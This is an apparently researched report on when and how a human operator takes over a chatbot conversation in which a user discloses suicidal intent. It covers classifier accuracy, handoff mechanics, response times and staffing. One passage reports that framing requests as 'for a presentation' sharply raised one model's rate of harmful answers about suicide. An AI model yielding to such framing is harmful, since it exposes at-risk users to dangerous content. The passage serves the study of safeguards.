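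Studies that assess callers during the call rely less on memory. In Gould and colleagues' *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), suicidal feelings among 1,085 callers fell significantly from the start to the end of the call. Just over a third took part in a follow-up within three weeks. Among this group, hopelessness and psychological pain had fallen further, but intent to die had not, and 43.2% had thought about suicide again. An operator might therefore help Ines get through the night, but she might still need help the following week.

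Typed conversations are closer to a takeover, but the evidence from them is somewhat weaker. In earlier studies that Gould and colleagues review, two thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's online chat found it helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal by the end. At Crisis Text Line, nearly 90% of all texters found the conversation helpful, and nearly half of suicidal texters felt less suicidal. People often make contact when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later without a counsellor.

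It is harder to establish whether crisis lines prevent deaths, partly because researchers can't ethically leave suicidal callers unanswered to form a control group. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites a 1997 analysis in which Lester combined 14 studies comparing suicide rates with the presence of suicide prevention centres. He found a significant preventive effect overall, though not every individual study did. The studies are now decades old, and such comparisons can't show whether the people who survived had used the centres.

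### Whether this carries over to someone who chose a machine

Ines found it easier to confide in a machine than in a person. A counsellor would use the same skills with her as with a caller, but would first have to persuade her to stay in the conversation.

That may affect more than the first few messages. In the study by Gould and colleagues, callers were much more likely to report a benefit if they felt that the counsellor had listened, worked on their problems with them and taken their safety seriously. Earlier research found that when a caller at imminent risk engaged more with the counsellor, the two were more likely to reduce the danger together, without the emergency services. If Ines resents the operator's arrival, the operator may learn too little to rule out an attempt, and may call an ambulance that a more willing user would not have needed.

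Follow-up calls from crisis lines offer a partial comparison, since the counsellor makes the contact. SPRC's *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* (2017) describes a study of these calls at six American crisis lines. Of the people interviewed, 79.6% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, and none said the calls had made things worse. Those at highest risk during their first call felt they benefited most. So people in serious danger can welcome contact they did not start, although these people had called the line first and knew who was calling them and why.

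How many flagged users operators help depends on how many they reach. Suppose they reached 42 of every 100, as in Sona's second phase, and half of those felt less suicidal afterwards, as on the chat and text lines. Then roughly 21 of the 100 would feel less suicidal, though some of them would have improved anyway. An operator who joins the chat might reach far more than 42 because the user is already there, or might lose users who would have kept talking to the model.

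A crisis line in India avoids the change of speaker by having a counsellor in the conversation from the first message. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) describes how more than 200 counsellors there use AI to help them write WhatsApp messages, but decide themselves what to send. The system has supported more than 200,000 conversations. Counsellors said it made their work less mentally demanding, but they worried about losing their skills and about whether their messages were still authentic. Ines would get a person from the start only if she wrote to the crisis line instead of the chatbot.

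## Whether the flag is accurate enough to summon a person

In a chatbot with live takeover, a person joins the conversation only after a safety flag. A missed flag leaves a user in danger with only the model, while a false one can bring a stranger into a novelist's drafting session. Current classifiers recognise plain statements of suicidal intent well, but danger is so rare that most of their flags would still be false. A service therefore needs a further check before a person joins.

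### What can trigger a takeover

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of explicit words | Plain statements | Hints, slang and private codes | Almost none |
| A classifier score on one message | Plain statements in many wordings | Danger that only earlier messages reveal | About a second |
| A classifier score on the whole conversation | Hints spread over several messages | Danger the user mentioned only in other chats | Seconds if it runs after every message; too late if it runs at the end |
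| A questionnaire | People who would not raise the subject themselves | People who conceal their thoughts, and anything that happens afterwards | Until the next questionnaire |
| The user's request | People who want to talk to a person | Everyone who does not ask | Until the user asks |
| The model's own decision | Danger that depends on the meaning of the conversation | Whatever the model misunderstands | One reply or several |

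A word list would have caught Ines's statement that she would end her life, but not her remark about the forwarding address. It would also flag school essays about suicide.

A classifier that scores single messages recognises more wordings but lacks context. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, in *Beyond Simulations*. The users had agreed to share their data. One user had explained a private code to Ash, with symbols for suicidal thoughts and colours for degrees of risk, where red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's safety classifier raised no flag, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

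The researchers also ran a separate language model four times on each conversation, and psychologists checked the conversations that this model flagged and the safety classifier did not. They confirmed 80 conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. In 77 of these, Ash had given crisis resources anyway. The classifier had caught 456 other conversations that the separate model flagged. Even if all of those were real cases, it caught only 85% of the real cases in this group. Most of the researchers work for Ash's developer, but the result reflects poorly on its classifier. It suggests that a service should let the chat model summon an operator as well.

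Some models would summon a person too late. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a scripted conversation about suicidal thoughts in which GPT-5-mini scored 8.6 out of 10 for crisis detection on the first message. The older GPT-4o caught up only around the ninth or tenth exchange, after the simulated user had made the crisis completely explicit.

### How many flags would be real

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot handled a million conversations, of which one in 1,000 involved real danger, and its classifier did as well as Sona's did in its benchmark test. It would flag all 1,000 dangerous conversations and two in every 309 harmless ones, or about 6,500 false alarms. Only about 13% of its flags would be real, so operators would enter six or seven harmless conversations for every dangerous one.

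Two errors in 309 conversations are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Glasner and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 97.7% to 99.8% for specificity, and the share of flags that are real varies widely across that range.

| Specificity | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | About 23,000 | 4% |
| 99.4% (measured) | About 6,500 | 13% |
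| 99.8% | About 2,000 | 33% |

Sensitivity has much less effect on this share. If the classifier caught only 94% of dangerous conversations, it would miss about 60 people in danger, but the share of flags that are real would hardly change. For half the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 1,000. To show that with 95% confidence, a developer would need to run it on about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms, nearly ten times as many as in Sona's test.

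The share of flags that are correct also depends on who uses the service. Clinicians who reviewed a random sample of 600 Ash conversations found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. The audit model flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its flags were correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the same error rates would lower that share to 11%.

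A general-purpose chatbot might produce fewer false alarms than Ash, because so many of its conversations are about unrelated topics such as spreadsheets, or more, because people also use it to write crime novels. A developer can find out by having clinicians check a random sample of its own chatbot's conversations, as Ash's developer did.

### Why a benchmark can flatter a classifier

Benchmarks contain a far higher share of dangerous conversations than ordinary traffic. In *MHDash* (2026), a set of 1,000 dialogues between simulated users and an AI, 34.4% fall into crisis-related categories. At that rate, about 99% of the flags from Sona's classifier would be correct, compared with 13% in the example above.

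The task also matters. Sona's test conversations came from CRADLE-Dialogue, a benchmark from *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026). It contains 600 dialogues, averaging 15 turns, that GPT-5 generated from Reddit posts. Experts labelled the earliest ambiguous sign of a crisis as an "alert" and the message that made the crisis explicit as a "confirm".

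Byun and colleagues then had models label each user message as it arrived, which is what a live takeover needs. The models had to identify the type of crisis and whether it was past or ongoing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 57 out of 100. F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. When the models only had to get the labels right for the dialogue as a whole, the best score rose to 70. The researchers concluded that current models were not reliable enough for real-time crisis intervention.

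Besides working from finished conversations, Sona's classifier had an easier task on the same benchmark, because it only had to decide whether to raise an alert. It also used a newer model. If the test drew on all 600 dialogues, it left out 233 that counted as neither dangerous nor harmless, including some with passive suicidal thoughts. Nearly half of the 309 dialogues counted as harmless must still have mentioned a past crisis, because only 160 of the 600 have no crisis label.

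The score of 57 may understate how well the models would summon an operator. A model lost points for labelling ongoing abuse as past, even though it had recognised the abuse and an operator could correct the timing with one question.

Expert labels are uncertain too. The CRADLE-Dialogue experts often disagreed before settling on final labels, and *DistressBench* (2026), another suicide and self-harm benchmark, reports that clinicians' safety labels for individual messages were unreliable. If clinicians can't agree on which message first shows danger, a service will also struggle to measure the time to first human message, because it has no clear point to start timing from.

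Benchmark conversations are also short. All but three of the 419 multi-turn conversations in DistressBench have exactly three user messages. *It is the journey not the destination* argues that risk often builds up over long dialogues, while safety tests mostly score the end of short scripted ones.

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested the effect of conversation length by inserting 400 statements, some of them suicidal, up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians classified the statements. The models did worse as the conversations got longer, while the clinicians' average F1 stayed at 86 out of 100. However, eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average after 200 turns. Repeating the instructions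 to the model recovered most of the loss in the therapy transcripts, so a service could repeat its classifier's instructions at regular intervals.

### Hints, other languages and fiction

The early alerts in the CRADLE-Dialogue benchmark were the hardest for models to find. One user says, "I'm officially 100 days clean today", which the experts read as a sign of a past crisis. All six models shown for that example missed it. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, missed 127 of the benchmark's 237 alerts. Another, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged 24.5% of the messages in which the experts saw no crisis. If its flags summoned an operator, almost every reasonably long harmless conversation would get one.

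In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 2,046 messages and found that all of them responded poorly to indirect or ambiguous signs of risk. Several were generally reliable when the user disclosed a crisis explicitly.

Most of this evidence is in English. DistressBench contains only English conversations, and Sona's participants all spoke English. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), which studied English posts from a Reddit suicide forum, mentions a comparable Korean collection, but that collection grades how harmful the text is, not how much danger its author is in. A false-alarm rate measured in English may not hold for someone who writes in Portuguese or switches between two languages. A developer should measure the rate separately for each language before letting a flag summon an operator.

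Fiction can cause false alarms or hide real danger. Byun and colleagues told their models to ignore hypothetical remarks and other people's crises, so their results do not measure how often a model would mistake a novelist's character for the novelist. Krishnan and colleagues' study of 516 posts is a rough substitute. A psychiatrist judged that 127 of the posts mentioned suicide without any clear sign that the writer was at risk, for example because the writer was worried about a friend. Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions written by the psychiatrist, scored 79 out of 100 at picking out these posts. OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to screen content, scored about 40. A service that relied on such a tool alone could send operators to many people who were only writing about suicide.

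A fictional or academic excuse can hide danger, and the nearest evidence for this comes from models' answers. Stamatis and colleagues gave several models prompts about suicide and self-harm, then added "This is for a presentation". The share of harmful answers from Kimi K2, a Chinese model, rose from 12.7% to 58.1%, though GPT-5's hardly changed. If such an excuse makes a model more likely to give a harmful answer, it may also make the model less likely to call an operator.

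### Adding a second check

A service can remove many false alarms by checking each flag again before it calls an operator. Ash does this with two models. A fast one picks out any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks whether the risk is real. A service could add a human reviewer after that.

Suppose each extra check keeps 95% of the real flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones. The fast screen takes half a second, the second model five seconds, and a reviewer who is free two minutes. These figures are assumptions, but the model times are realistic. Krishnan and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 0.56 seconds per post, and a system combining several models took about nine times as long. Applied to the million conversations above, the checks would have these effects:

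| Checks | Real flags left | False flags left | Share real | Real cases missed | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast screen | 1,000 | 6,500 | 13% | 0 | Half a second |
| Fast screen and second model | 950 | 650 | 59% | 50 | 5.5 seconds |
| Fast screen, second model and reviewer | 900 | 65 | 93% | 100 | About 2 minutes |

The second model offers a better tradeoff than the reviewer. It removes nearly 6,000 false alarms in five seconds but misses 50 real cases. The reviewer removes fewer than 600 false alarms and misses about 50 more real cases, and Ines might close the window during the two minutes the review takes.

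The table is based on the assumption that the checks make different mistakes. If both models mistake the same short stories for confessions, the second will dismiss far fewer than 90% of the false alarms. Reviewers may also forward doubtful cases, as happened with the school alerts in Lawrence. The system that combined several models graded severity less accurately than Claude Haiku 4.5 did alone, so a more elaborate system does not always help.

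Asking the user may be a better check. Glasner and colleagues instructed Sona to ask a direct safety question when several warning signs appeared together, such as hopelessness, giving possessions away or sudden calm after depression. The model in Ines's chat also asked whether she was all right, and she then said plainly what she had only hinted at. A novelist could reply that the line belongs to a character. This check takes one exchange and involves no stranger, but it fails if a person in danger denies being in danger.

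### Where to set the threshold

A service must also set the score at which it summons an operator. Since someone may die if the system misses a real emergency, there is a strong case for a low threshold, despite the extra false alarms.

The strength of that case depends on how much an operator helps. Suppose takeover prevented one death for every 100 real cases it reached. If 13% of flags were real, operators would interrupt about 650 harmless conversations for each life saved. If only 4% were real, they would interrupt about 2,300. Many people would accept 650 awkward interruptions to save a life, but no trial has measured the benefit of takeover, and the rate assumed here may be far too high.

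The interruptions may do more than embarrass people. Krishnan and colleagues warn that overreacting can deter people from seeking help later, partly because they lose a place where they felt safe enough to disclose. Constant false alarms can also make staff less attentive to real ones.

When a service lowers its threshold, the flags it gains are the most doubtful ones, so the average share of real flags can be misleading. In the Ash audit in September 2025, psychologists reviewed conversations that the audit model had flagged in at least one of its four runs and the safety classifier had missed. There were too many to keep up with, so in December the researchers required three of the four runs to agree. Reviews fell from 276 to 68, while confirmed cases fell only from 45 to 35. Each sample contained 10,000 conversations, though from different months. The lower threshold meant about 21 more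 reviews for each extra case. That may be acceptable if someone only reads the chat, but it is much harder to justify if an operator interrupts 20 people to find one more case.

Changing the model can unintentionally shift the threshold. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that when three models checked the same 3,000 items for a crisis, Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The models mostly agreed on which items showed a crisis, but a service that switched from GPT-5 to Claude would send its operators about 50% more flags. It would need to retest the threshold after every change of model.

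A high score also doesn't always mean the danger is urgent. In Krishnan and colleagues' study, OpenAI's moderation tool put 69 of 123 posts from the second most serious category into the most serious one. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded severity better, though the same psychiatrist designed the scale, rated the posts and wrote the model's instructions. The top category included past attempts as well as imminent ones, and someone describing an attempt from last year may not need an operator immediately.

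A service could use graded responses instead of a single threshold. A low score would bring up a banner, and an uncertain score would make the model ask the user directly about suicide. An operator would enter only if the user stated a current intention to attempt suicide, or if their answer left serious concern. Ines would be connected to an operator immediately. Glasner and colleagues also suggest reserving direct contact from clinicians for more acute disclosures.

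## How control passes to a person, and how long each step takes

Once the flag on Ines's message has passed the service's checks, a person has to take over writing from the model. Businesses that answer customers on messaging apps already make this switch, and their software has workable rules to keep a bot and an employee from replying at once. The wait is harder to shorten, and some suicidal crises leave only a few minutes to respond. The length of the wait depends mainly on how soon an operator picks up the chat and how much they read before writing.

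### Who may write, and when

The switch begins when a classifier flags Ines's message and the service decides the flag warrants an operator. The service then stops or restricts the reply the model is writing, marks the conversation as waiting and alerts the operators on duty. One operator claims the conversation, reads what Ines wrote and sends her a message. Later, the operator closes the conversation or returns it to the model.

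To prevent two replies to the same message, or no reply at all, the service can assign the conversation a state that determines who may reply. The table shows one workable arrangement. Ines can write at any point.

| State | Who may write to Ines | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The model | A safety flag |
| Checking | The model, but only to respond to the disclosure and ask about her safety | The service confirms or dismisses the flag |
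| Waiting | The restricted model, or an automatic holding message | An operator claims the conversation |
| Claimed | The same as while waiting; the operator is reading | The operator sends a first message |
| Human control | The operator | The operator closes or returns the conversation, or loses connection |
| Returned | The model, with a note from the operator | A new flag |
| Closed | Nobody | Ines writes again |

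Here the model can write until the operator's first message goes out. A stricter service could stop the model from writing as soon as an operator claims the chat. That would keep their messages from clashing, but Ines would get no replies while the operator was reading.

Chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it, so the first words may appear before the classifier has finished checking the user's message. A service could hold back every reply for the half second or so that a fast classifier needs, and most users would barely notice. For a slower second check, it would do better to let the model begin with a short response to the disclosure, approved in advance by clinicians. Cutting the reply off halfway would be the worst choice, because if Ines saw "I'm so sorry you're" and then nothing, she might think the chatbot had broken down because of what she told it.

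### How Messenger gives one party the right to reply

Meta, which owns the Messenger app, publishes its rules for businesses that connect several programs to one account. One program might run a sales bot, for example, while another gives human staff an inbox. Meta's *Conversation Routing*, which has replaced an older system called Handover Protocol, describes the program responsible for answering a particular customer as the "thread owner". Ownership can change in four ways:

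- The owner passes control to another program.
- The owner releases control, which leaves the conversation to a default program chosen by the business.
- Another program takes control, if the business allows it to.
- Another program requests control, and the owner grants or ignores the request.

A chatbot company could use the same scheme, with the model as one program and the operators' inbox as another. The inbox would need to be able to take control without requesting it, because a request might go unanswered if the model's software had failed. Meta's example is a customer care program that takes over because a marketing bot is sending invalid responses.

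Two details of the scheme would help in a crisis. A business can send the bot's last message and transfer control in a single command, so Ines would be less likely to read that a counsellor was coming when the transfer had never started. Also, when an employee replies from Meta's own business inbox to a conversation that another program controls, control moves to the inbox, so an operator in a hurry has no extra button to remember.

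Programs without control can still follow the conversation. Meta's *Handover Protocol*, the documentation for the older system, describes a "standby" channel that sends them incoming messages so that they have the context if control passes to them. An operator could use such a channel to read Ines's messages while the restricted model was still answering her. But the operator's program might reply too soon. Meta's *messaging_handovers Webhook Event Reference*, a technical guide, therefore instructs developers taking over from Meta's own AI agent to reply only after receiving notice that control has passed.

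Meta built this system for commerce. When its AI agent hands a customer to a business, it can attach one of four reasons: intent to buy, a completed payment, a request for a human, or "other". A suicidal customer would presumably be labelled "other", which would not warn the employee who opened the chat. Meta tells developers to allow for more reasons in future.

Control also belongs to a program rather than a named person. If twenty operators share one inbox, these rules stop the bot from replying, but the inbox software still has to assign the conversation to one of them.

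### When the switch goes wrong

The model and a person can easily both reply to the same message. If a business connects several programs to Messenger without choosing a default, they all receive each message and can answer it. Meta leaves the business to prevent duplicates. Ines might then see a counsellor asking whether she is safe, followed by the model's offer to finish her letter. Even if only one party controls the conversation at a time, the model may be halfway through generating a reply when control changes. The service can number each change of control and discard any reply that carries an old number.

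Two operators can claim the same chat if a claim is only a signal to colleagues. For example, two of Sona's clinicians could have added the "eyes" emoji to an alert in the same second. Ines would then have two strangers in her chat, whereas on the telephone the second clinician would probably get an engaged tone. The software should check that the conversation is free and record the operator's name in one indivisible step, so that the slower operator learns immediately that a colleague has taken the chat.

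If nobody claims the chat, the service needs to know why. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard for recording work that people and AI systems share. One requirement is that software can distinguish a deliberate refusal from silence or a timeout. The paper's examples come from business, such as approving a refund, but the distinction matters here too. If an operator declines because he doesn't speak Portuguese, the service can look for someone who does, whereas silence may only mean that he hasn't seen the alert. After perhaps 30 seconds without a claim, the service should alert more people. After a minute or two, it should stop telling Ines that someone is about to join and offer her a warm handoff to a crisis line.

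The user may leave before the operator writes. On a phone, closing the app can look the same to the service as briefly switching to another one, so the service shouldn't drop the case as soon as the user seems to have left. The operator can leave a message for Ines to find when she returns, and most of the people Sona's clinicians never reached kept using the chatbot. But since Ines has said she will act tonight, the service also has to try any other contact it has for her, such as her sister.

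Operators can also lose contact when a laptop crashes or a connection drops. In Messenger, control lapses after 24 hours of inactivity, and a program can extend it for up to seven days. That suits a shop whose staff need time to look up a product. A crisis service would need to check every few seconds that the operator was still connected. After perhaps 20 seconds without a connection, it would need to return the chat to the front of the queue, with everything the first operator had written. Meanwhile, the restricted model could tell Ines that the counsellor had lost connection.

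The last step, returning control to the model, can also go wrong. According to WOZTELL's *Pass Thread Control to Another App*, a guide to chatbot software for Messenger, the chatbot stays disabled after a transfer until the employee moves the conversation to "Done". If an operator forgot to do this, Ines could write again at three in the morning and get no reply. If the operator returned control without explanation, the model might go back to the letter to her landlord. Meta lets a program attach information when it passes control, which an operator could use to tell the model what happened and what Ines agreed to do.

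### What changes when the user is speaking

A service can hold back a typed reply while an operator takes control, but a caller has already heard part of a spoken sentence by the time anyone decides to stop it. They would also notice a gap sooner. Thirty seconds without a message is ordinary in a chat, but that much silence on a call suggests that the line is dead.

The service has to cut the model's audio before connecting the operator and stop the model from taking turns, or it may start talking whenever Ines pauses. The operator also can't easily skim a recording. At about 150 words a minute, a 3,000-word conversation takes 20 minutes to play. Operators would need an automatic transcript, which might miss the "not" in "I'm not safe". Once connected, though, they can hear things that text wouldn't show, such as slurred speech or another person in the room.

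### What the operator reads first

An operator who reads about 240 words a minute needs twelve and a half minutes to read a 3,000-word transcript, but less than 40 seconds to read a 150-word summary. Ines's exchange about the lease might be 400 words long, which would take a minute and 40 seconds. The transcript of someone who had confided in a chatbot all evening could easily be several thousand words long.

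Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, suggests that software handing a failing task to a person should pass on the full conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task, and a readable summary of what the software was doing and why it stopped. The user should never have to repeat anything. In Ines's case, the person taking over would receive the whole chat, the half-written letter, the flagged message and a few lines about what the model had told her since.

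However, Xu's experiment gives the idea little support. Software with a monitor that could call for a human succeeded in 83.56% of 517 runs, compared with 75.78% of 512 runs without the monitor. But only three runs led to a handoff, and only one counted as a success, so handoffs can't explain the improvement. The runs lasted about a tenth of a millisecond on average, which is too short for a person to have taken part.

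A summary saves nearly twelve minutes on the long transcript, but it may be wrong. The model that writes it might treat the missing forwarding address as a detail about the lease and leave it out. It might also mix up past and present, as models sometimes did in the tests by Byun and colleagues. For example, "user has had suicidal thoughts" would make Ines's plan for tonight sound like something in the past. If the chat model had misinterpreted her messages throughout the conversation, its summary would probably repeat the error.

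Some of these errors do little harm. If the summary omits that Ines has told nobody, the operator may ask whether her family knows, and she will correct them with some irritation. But if it omits that she has already hurt herself, the operator may spend ten minutes on the wrong emergency. The operator would catch many of the dangerous errors by first asking Ines whether she is safe right now, because the answer comes from her and not from the summary.

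A sensible compromise is to show the operator a 150-word summary together with the last few messages word for word. If those messages came to 200 words, the operator could read both in about a minute and a half, then read the rest of the transcript while Ines was typing. The operator should see her original words before deciding whether to call an ambulance or close the chat. Reading the whole transcript first would make sense only if an uninformed first message did more harm than a twelve-minute wait, which seems unlikely when the danger is immediate.

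### A time budget

The time to the first human message is the sum of the step times. The table gives a fast case and a slow case, and both assume an operator is free. If all the operators were busy, Ines would also wait in a queue.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the message | 0.6 seconds | 5 seconds | Krishnan and colleagues' times for one model and for several combined |
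| Check the flag | None | 2 minutes | Assumption: a plain statement needs no check, and a doubtful one goes to a reviewer |
| Stop the model and alert operators | 1 second | 1 second | Assumption |
| Claim the conversation | 10 seconds | 7 minutes | Assumption for an operator at the screen; median time to a first contact attempt in Sona's second phase |
| Read | 38 seconds | 12.5 minutes | 150 or 3,000 words at 240 words a minute |
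| Write the first message | 20 seconds | 1 minute | Assumption: 13 or 40 words at 40 words a minute |
| Total | About 70 seconds | About 23 minutes | |

Software accounts for very little of either total. In the slow case, reading takes more than half of the time and claiming the chat takes nearly a third. The seven-minute estimate for claiming the chat may be too high, because it includes anything Sona's clinicians read before they picked up the phone, and those clinicians were not watching a live chat. Still, a good summary and operators already at their screens would shorten the wait far more than a faster classifier would.

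An operator could also send a message before reading the conversation, such as "I'm a counsellor, I'm here and I'm reading what you wrote." This could reach Ines about half a minute after her message, and it might be enough to keep her in the chat. But a company could then report a wait of 30 seconds while its users waited another ten minutes for a reply to anything they had said. Companies that publish wait times should give both the time to the first message and the time to the first reply that responds to what the user wrote.

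### Silence, a holding message or a restricted model

Even 70 seconds is a long time for someone who has just said she is going to die. During the wait, the service can leave the chat silent, show a fixed message or let a restricted model keep replying.

Silence avoids the risk of a harmful reply. But Ines has just talked about this for the first time, and she may take the lack of an answer as rejection. She would also have no reason to keep the window open. Silence is acceptable for little longer than the few seconds any chatbot takes to reply.

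With a fixed message, the service can tell Ines that a person is joining, give a realistic estimate of when, and show the number of a crisis line. Clinicians can approve every word in advance. But if Ines replies that she is scared and receives the same text again, she'll know that nobody has read her reply. The estimate is also a promise that the service would have to withdraw if no operator came.

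A restricted model can respond to Ines. It might acknowledge what she writes, ask whether she is alone, encourage her to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself, and repeat how to get emergency help. It would not return to the letter or begin an exercise that the operator would have to interrupt. Therabot's designers similarly kept the chatbot in the conversation while staff tried to telephone. The operator would also benefit, because Ines might already have answered their first questions.

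However, each extra message gives the model another chance to make a mistake, and the operator's summary goes out of date as the conversation continues. If the model does well, Ines may also see no reason to accept a replacement.

Nobody seems to have compared the three designs in a trial. The restricted model looks best for waits of more than about half a minute, but the service shouldn't rely on it indefinitely, because models have handled long conversations less well than single disclosures. By the tenth minute, the model would also be doing the counselling that the service had assigned to a person.

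### How quickly suicidal crises develop

The best-known figures on how quickly suicidal thoughts lead to an attempt come from *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009), which is based on interviews with 82 patients at the university psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6% said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first current thought of suicide and the attempt, and 74.4% said the same of the time between the decision and the attempt.

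A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day. Patients whose crisis had lasted more than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent, while impulsiveness made no measurable difference. The people an operator has the most time to reach may therefore be the most determined. *Association between the onset timing of suicidal ideation and the means* similarly reports that patients with schizophrenia whose suicidal thoughts began before the day of the attempt used more severe means than those whose thoughts began that day.

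Most of the Innsbruck patients were alone when the idea came to them, but 76.8% had some contact with another person before the attempt, usually by telephone with a partner, relative or friend. Sixteen told that person they wanted to die, and 25 felt they had hinted at it. Because patients rarely had contact with professionals at this stage, Deisenhammer and colleagues saw little scope for professional help and recommended teaching the public to recognise the signs. But their patients had no chatbot to confide in, and a counsellor who can join a chat within a minute is much easier to reach than any professional was in 2005.

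An important limitation for takeover is that the study includes only people who went on to make an attempt. This excludes anyone who never reached the hospital because a friend talked them out of it or the crisis passed after six hours. The patients also estimated the times from memory, and may have wanted the attempt to seem more or less deliberate than it was. An operator can measure time only from when Ines presses send, which could be at any point between the first thought and the attempt.

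Other studies of people who attempted suicide give somewhat longer times. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters* (Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues) found a median of 30 minutes in India, with the middle half of cases between five minutes and two hours. Those who took more than two hours were more likely to have a mood disorder and to have seen a health professional recently. *When?*, a page from Harvard's Means Matter suicide prevention project, cites a 2001 study of people who had nearly died, in which 24% reported less than five minutes between decision and attempt and another 47% reported an hour or less. Self-injury without any wish to die can happen just as quickly, and *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* reports that the time from thought to act is usually one to 30 minutes.

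People who suddenly decide to attempt suicide may still have doubts. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people who had attempted suicide described the decision as spontaneous, yet the interviews indicated that they were still torn when they made it. Ines might therefore still have doubts that an operator could discuss with her, even after she had announced her decision.

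*The forever decision* (2024), which draws on survivors' accounts, found that the process leading to the final crisis often spans years and that some people make preparations years before an attempt. This doesn't contradict the Innsbruck figures, which cover only the most recent crisis. Two thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before. Family, friends and clinicians may therefore have years to help, even if an operator has only minutes.

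### How long suicidal states last

Interviews after an attempt can't show how long suicidal states last in people who don't act on them. *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, by Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, tracked these states in 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, participants used their phones to rate, from 0 to 10, their desire and their intent to kill themselves at that moment. Surveys arrived five times a day, and on some occasions continued every ten minutes for an hour. Participants completed 20,255 surveys in all.

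The results depended heavily on how often the researchers asked. Severe desire, a rating of 8 or more, lasted an estimated 9.5 hours on average in the widely spaced surveys but 1.4 hours in the closely spaced ones. For severe intent, which is closer to what Ines expressed, the estimates were 9.4 and 1.2 hours. When the researchers combined all the surveys, both estimates were about three hours. Six people reported high intent only in the ten-minute surveys, so someone who checked on them every few hours would have missed it.

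Among participants who seldom reported any intent, a typical episode was shorter still, at 49 minutes or less. Desire tended to come before intent, and the link was strongest two to three hours later, which Coppersmith and colleagues see as a possible window for intervention. A chatbot that detected the desire during those hours might help before the user triggered a critical flag.

The participants had volunteered to answer questions about suicide for six weeks, and the statistical models included only those who answered often and whose ratings varied. The researchers chose the boundary for "severe" themselves. They recorded no suicidal behaviour, so their figures don't show how often a severe state leads to an attempt, or how soon.

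### Whether an operator can arrive in time

If all the Innsbruck patients had written to a chatbot at the moment they decided, an operator who took just over ten minutes would have been too late for about three quarters of them. In the 2001 study of people who nearly died, a five-minute delay would have been too late for about a quarter. Some people might have written later, leaving even less time. For others, writing might have delayed the attempt.

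Coppersmith and colleagues' results allow a more hopeful calculation. In their model, the chance of leaving a severe state is constant over time. If the state lasts *m* hours on average, the share of people still in it after *t* hours is *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>, however long they had been in it before they wrote. The lower figure in each row below uses their estimate of 1.2 hours for severe intent, and the higher figure uses the estimate of three hours.

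| Delay | Where the delay comes from | Share still at severe intent |
|---|---|---|
| 70 seconds | Fast case in the time budget | 98–99% |
| 7 minutes | Sona's median time to a first contact attempt | 91–96% |
| 23 minutes | Slow case in the time budget | 73–88% |
| 1 hour | OpenAI's aim for its alerts | 43–72% |

By this measure, an operator who took 23 minutes to join would still find most users at severe intent, if they had stayed in the chat. The others might not be safe, since their intent might only have fallen to moderate and could rise again.

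The two calculations differ so much because they are based on different groups of people. The Innsbruck patients had all attempted suicide, while Coppersmith and colleagues followed people with suicidal thoughts and did not track attempts. A classifier can't tell which group a user belongs to, so a service has to plan for the faster one. It needs an operator who can send a first message within a minute or two, and a model that can respond safely until then. If the operator will take longer, the service should still send one, because many users will have more time than the Innsbruck patients did. Ines wrote "tonight", which could mean in five minutes or after midnight, so the operator should ask her when.

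## How many people it takes

The 70-second case in the time budget assumed that an operator was free when Ines's message arrived. Whether one is free depends on how many flags come in, how long each takes to handle and how many operators are on duty. Flags arrive at random, so a service with only enough staff for its average workload will leave many users waiting.

### The waiting-line model

Call centres plan their staffing with Erlang C, a formula that Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges about a century ago. Its inputs are the number of flags per hour, the handling time *h* and the number of operators on duty, *N*. Multiplying flags per hour by handling time in hours gives the workload *a*, the average number of busy operators.

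Suppose a service gets 12 flags an hour and each occupies an operator for 40 minutes. The workload is 12 × 40/60 = 8 operators. The 40 minutes is an assumption, but it is realistic given the average conversation lengths on the 988 crisis line. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts these at 30 minutes for web chats and 53 minutes for text messages in September 2025.

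The chance that a flagged user has to wait is

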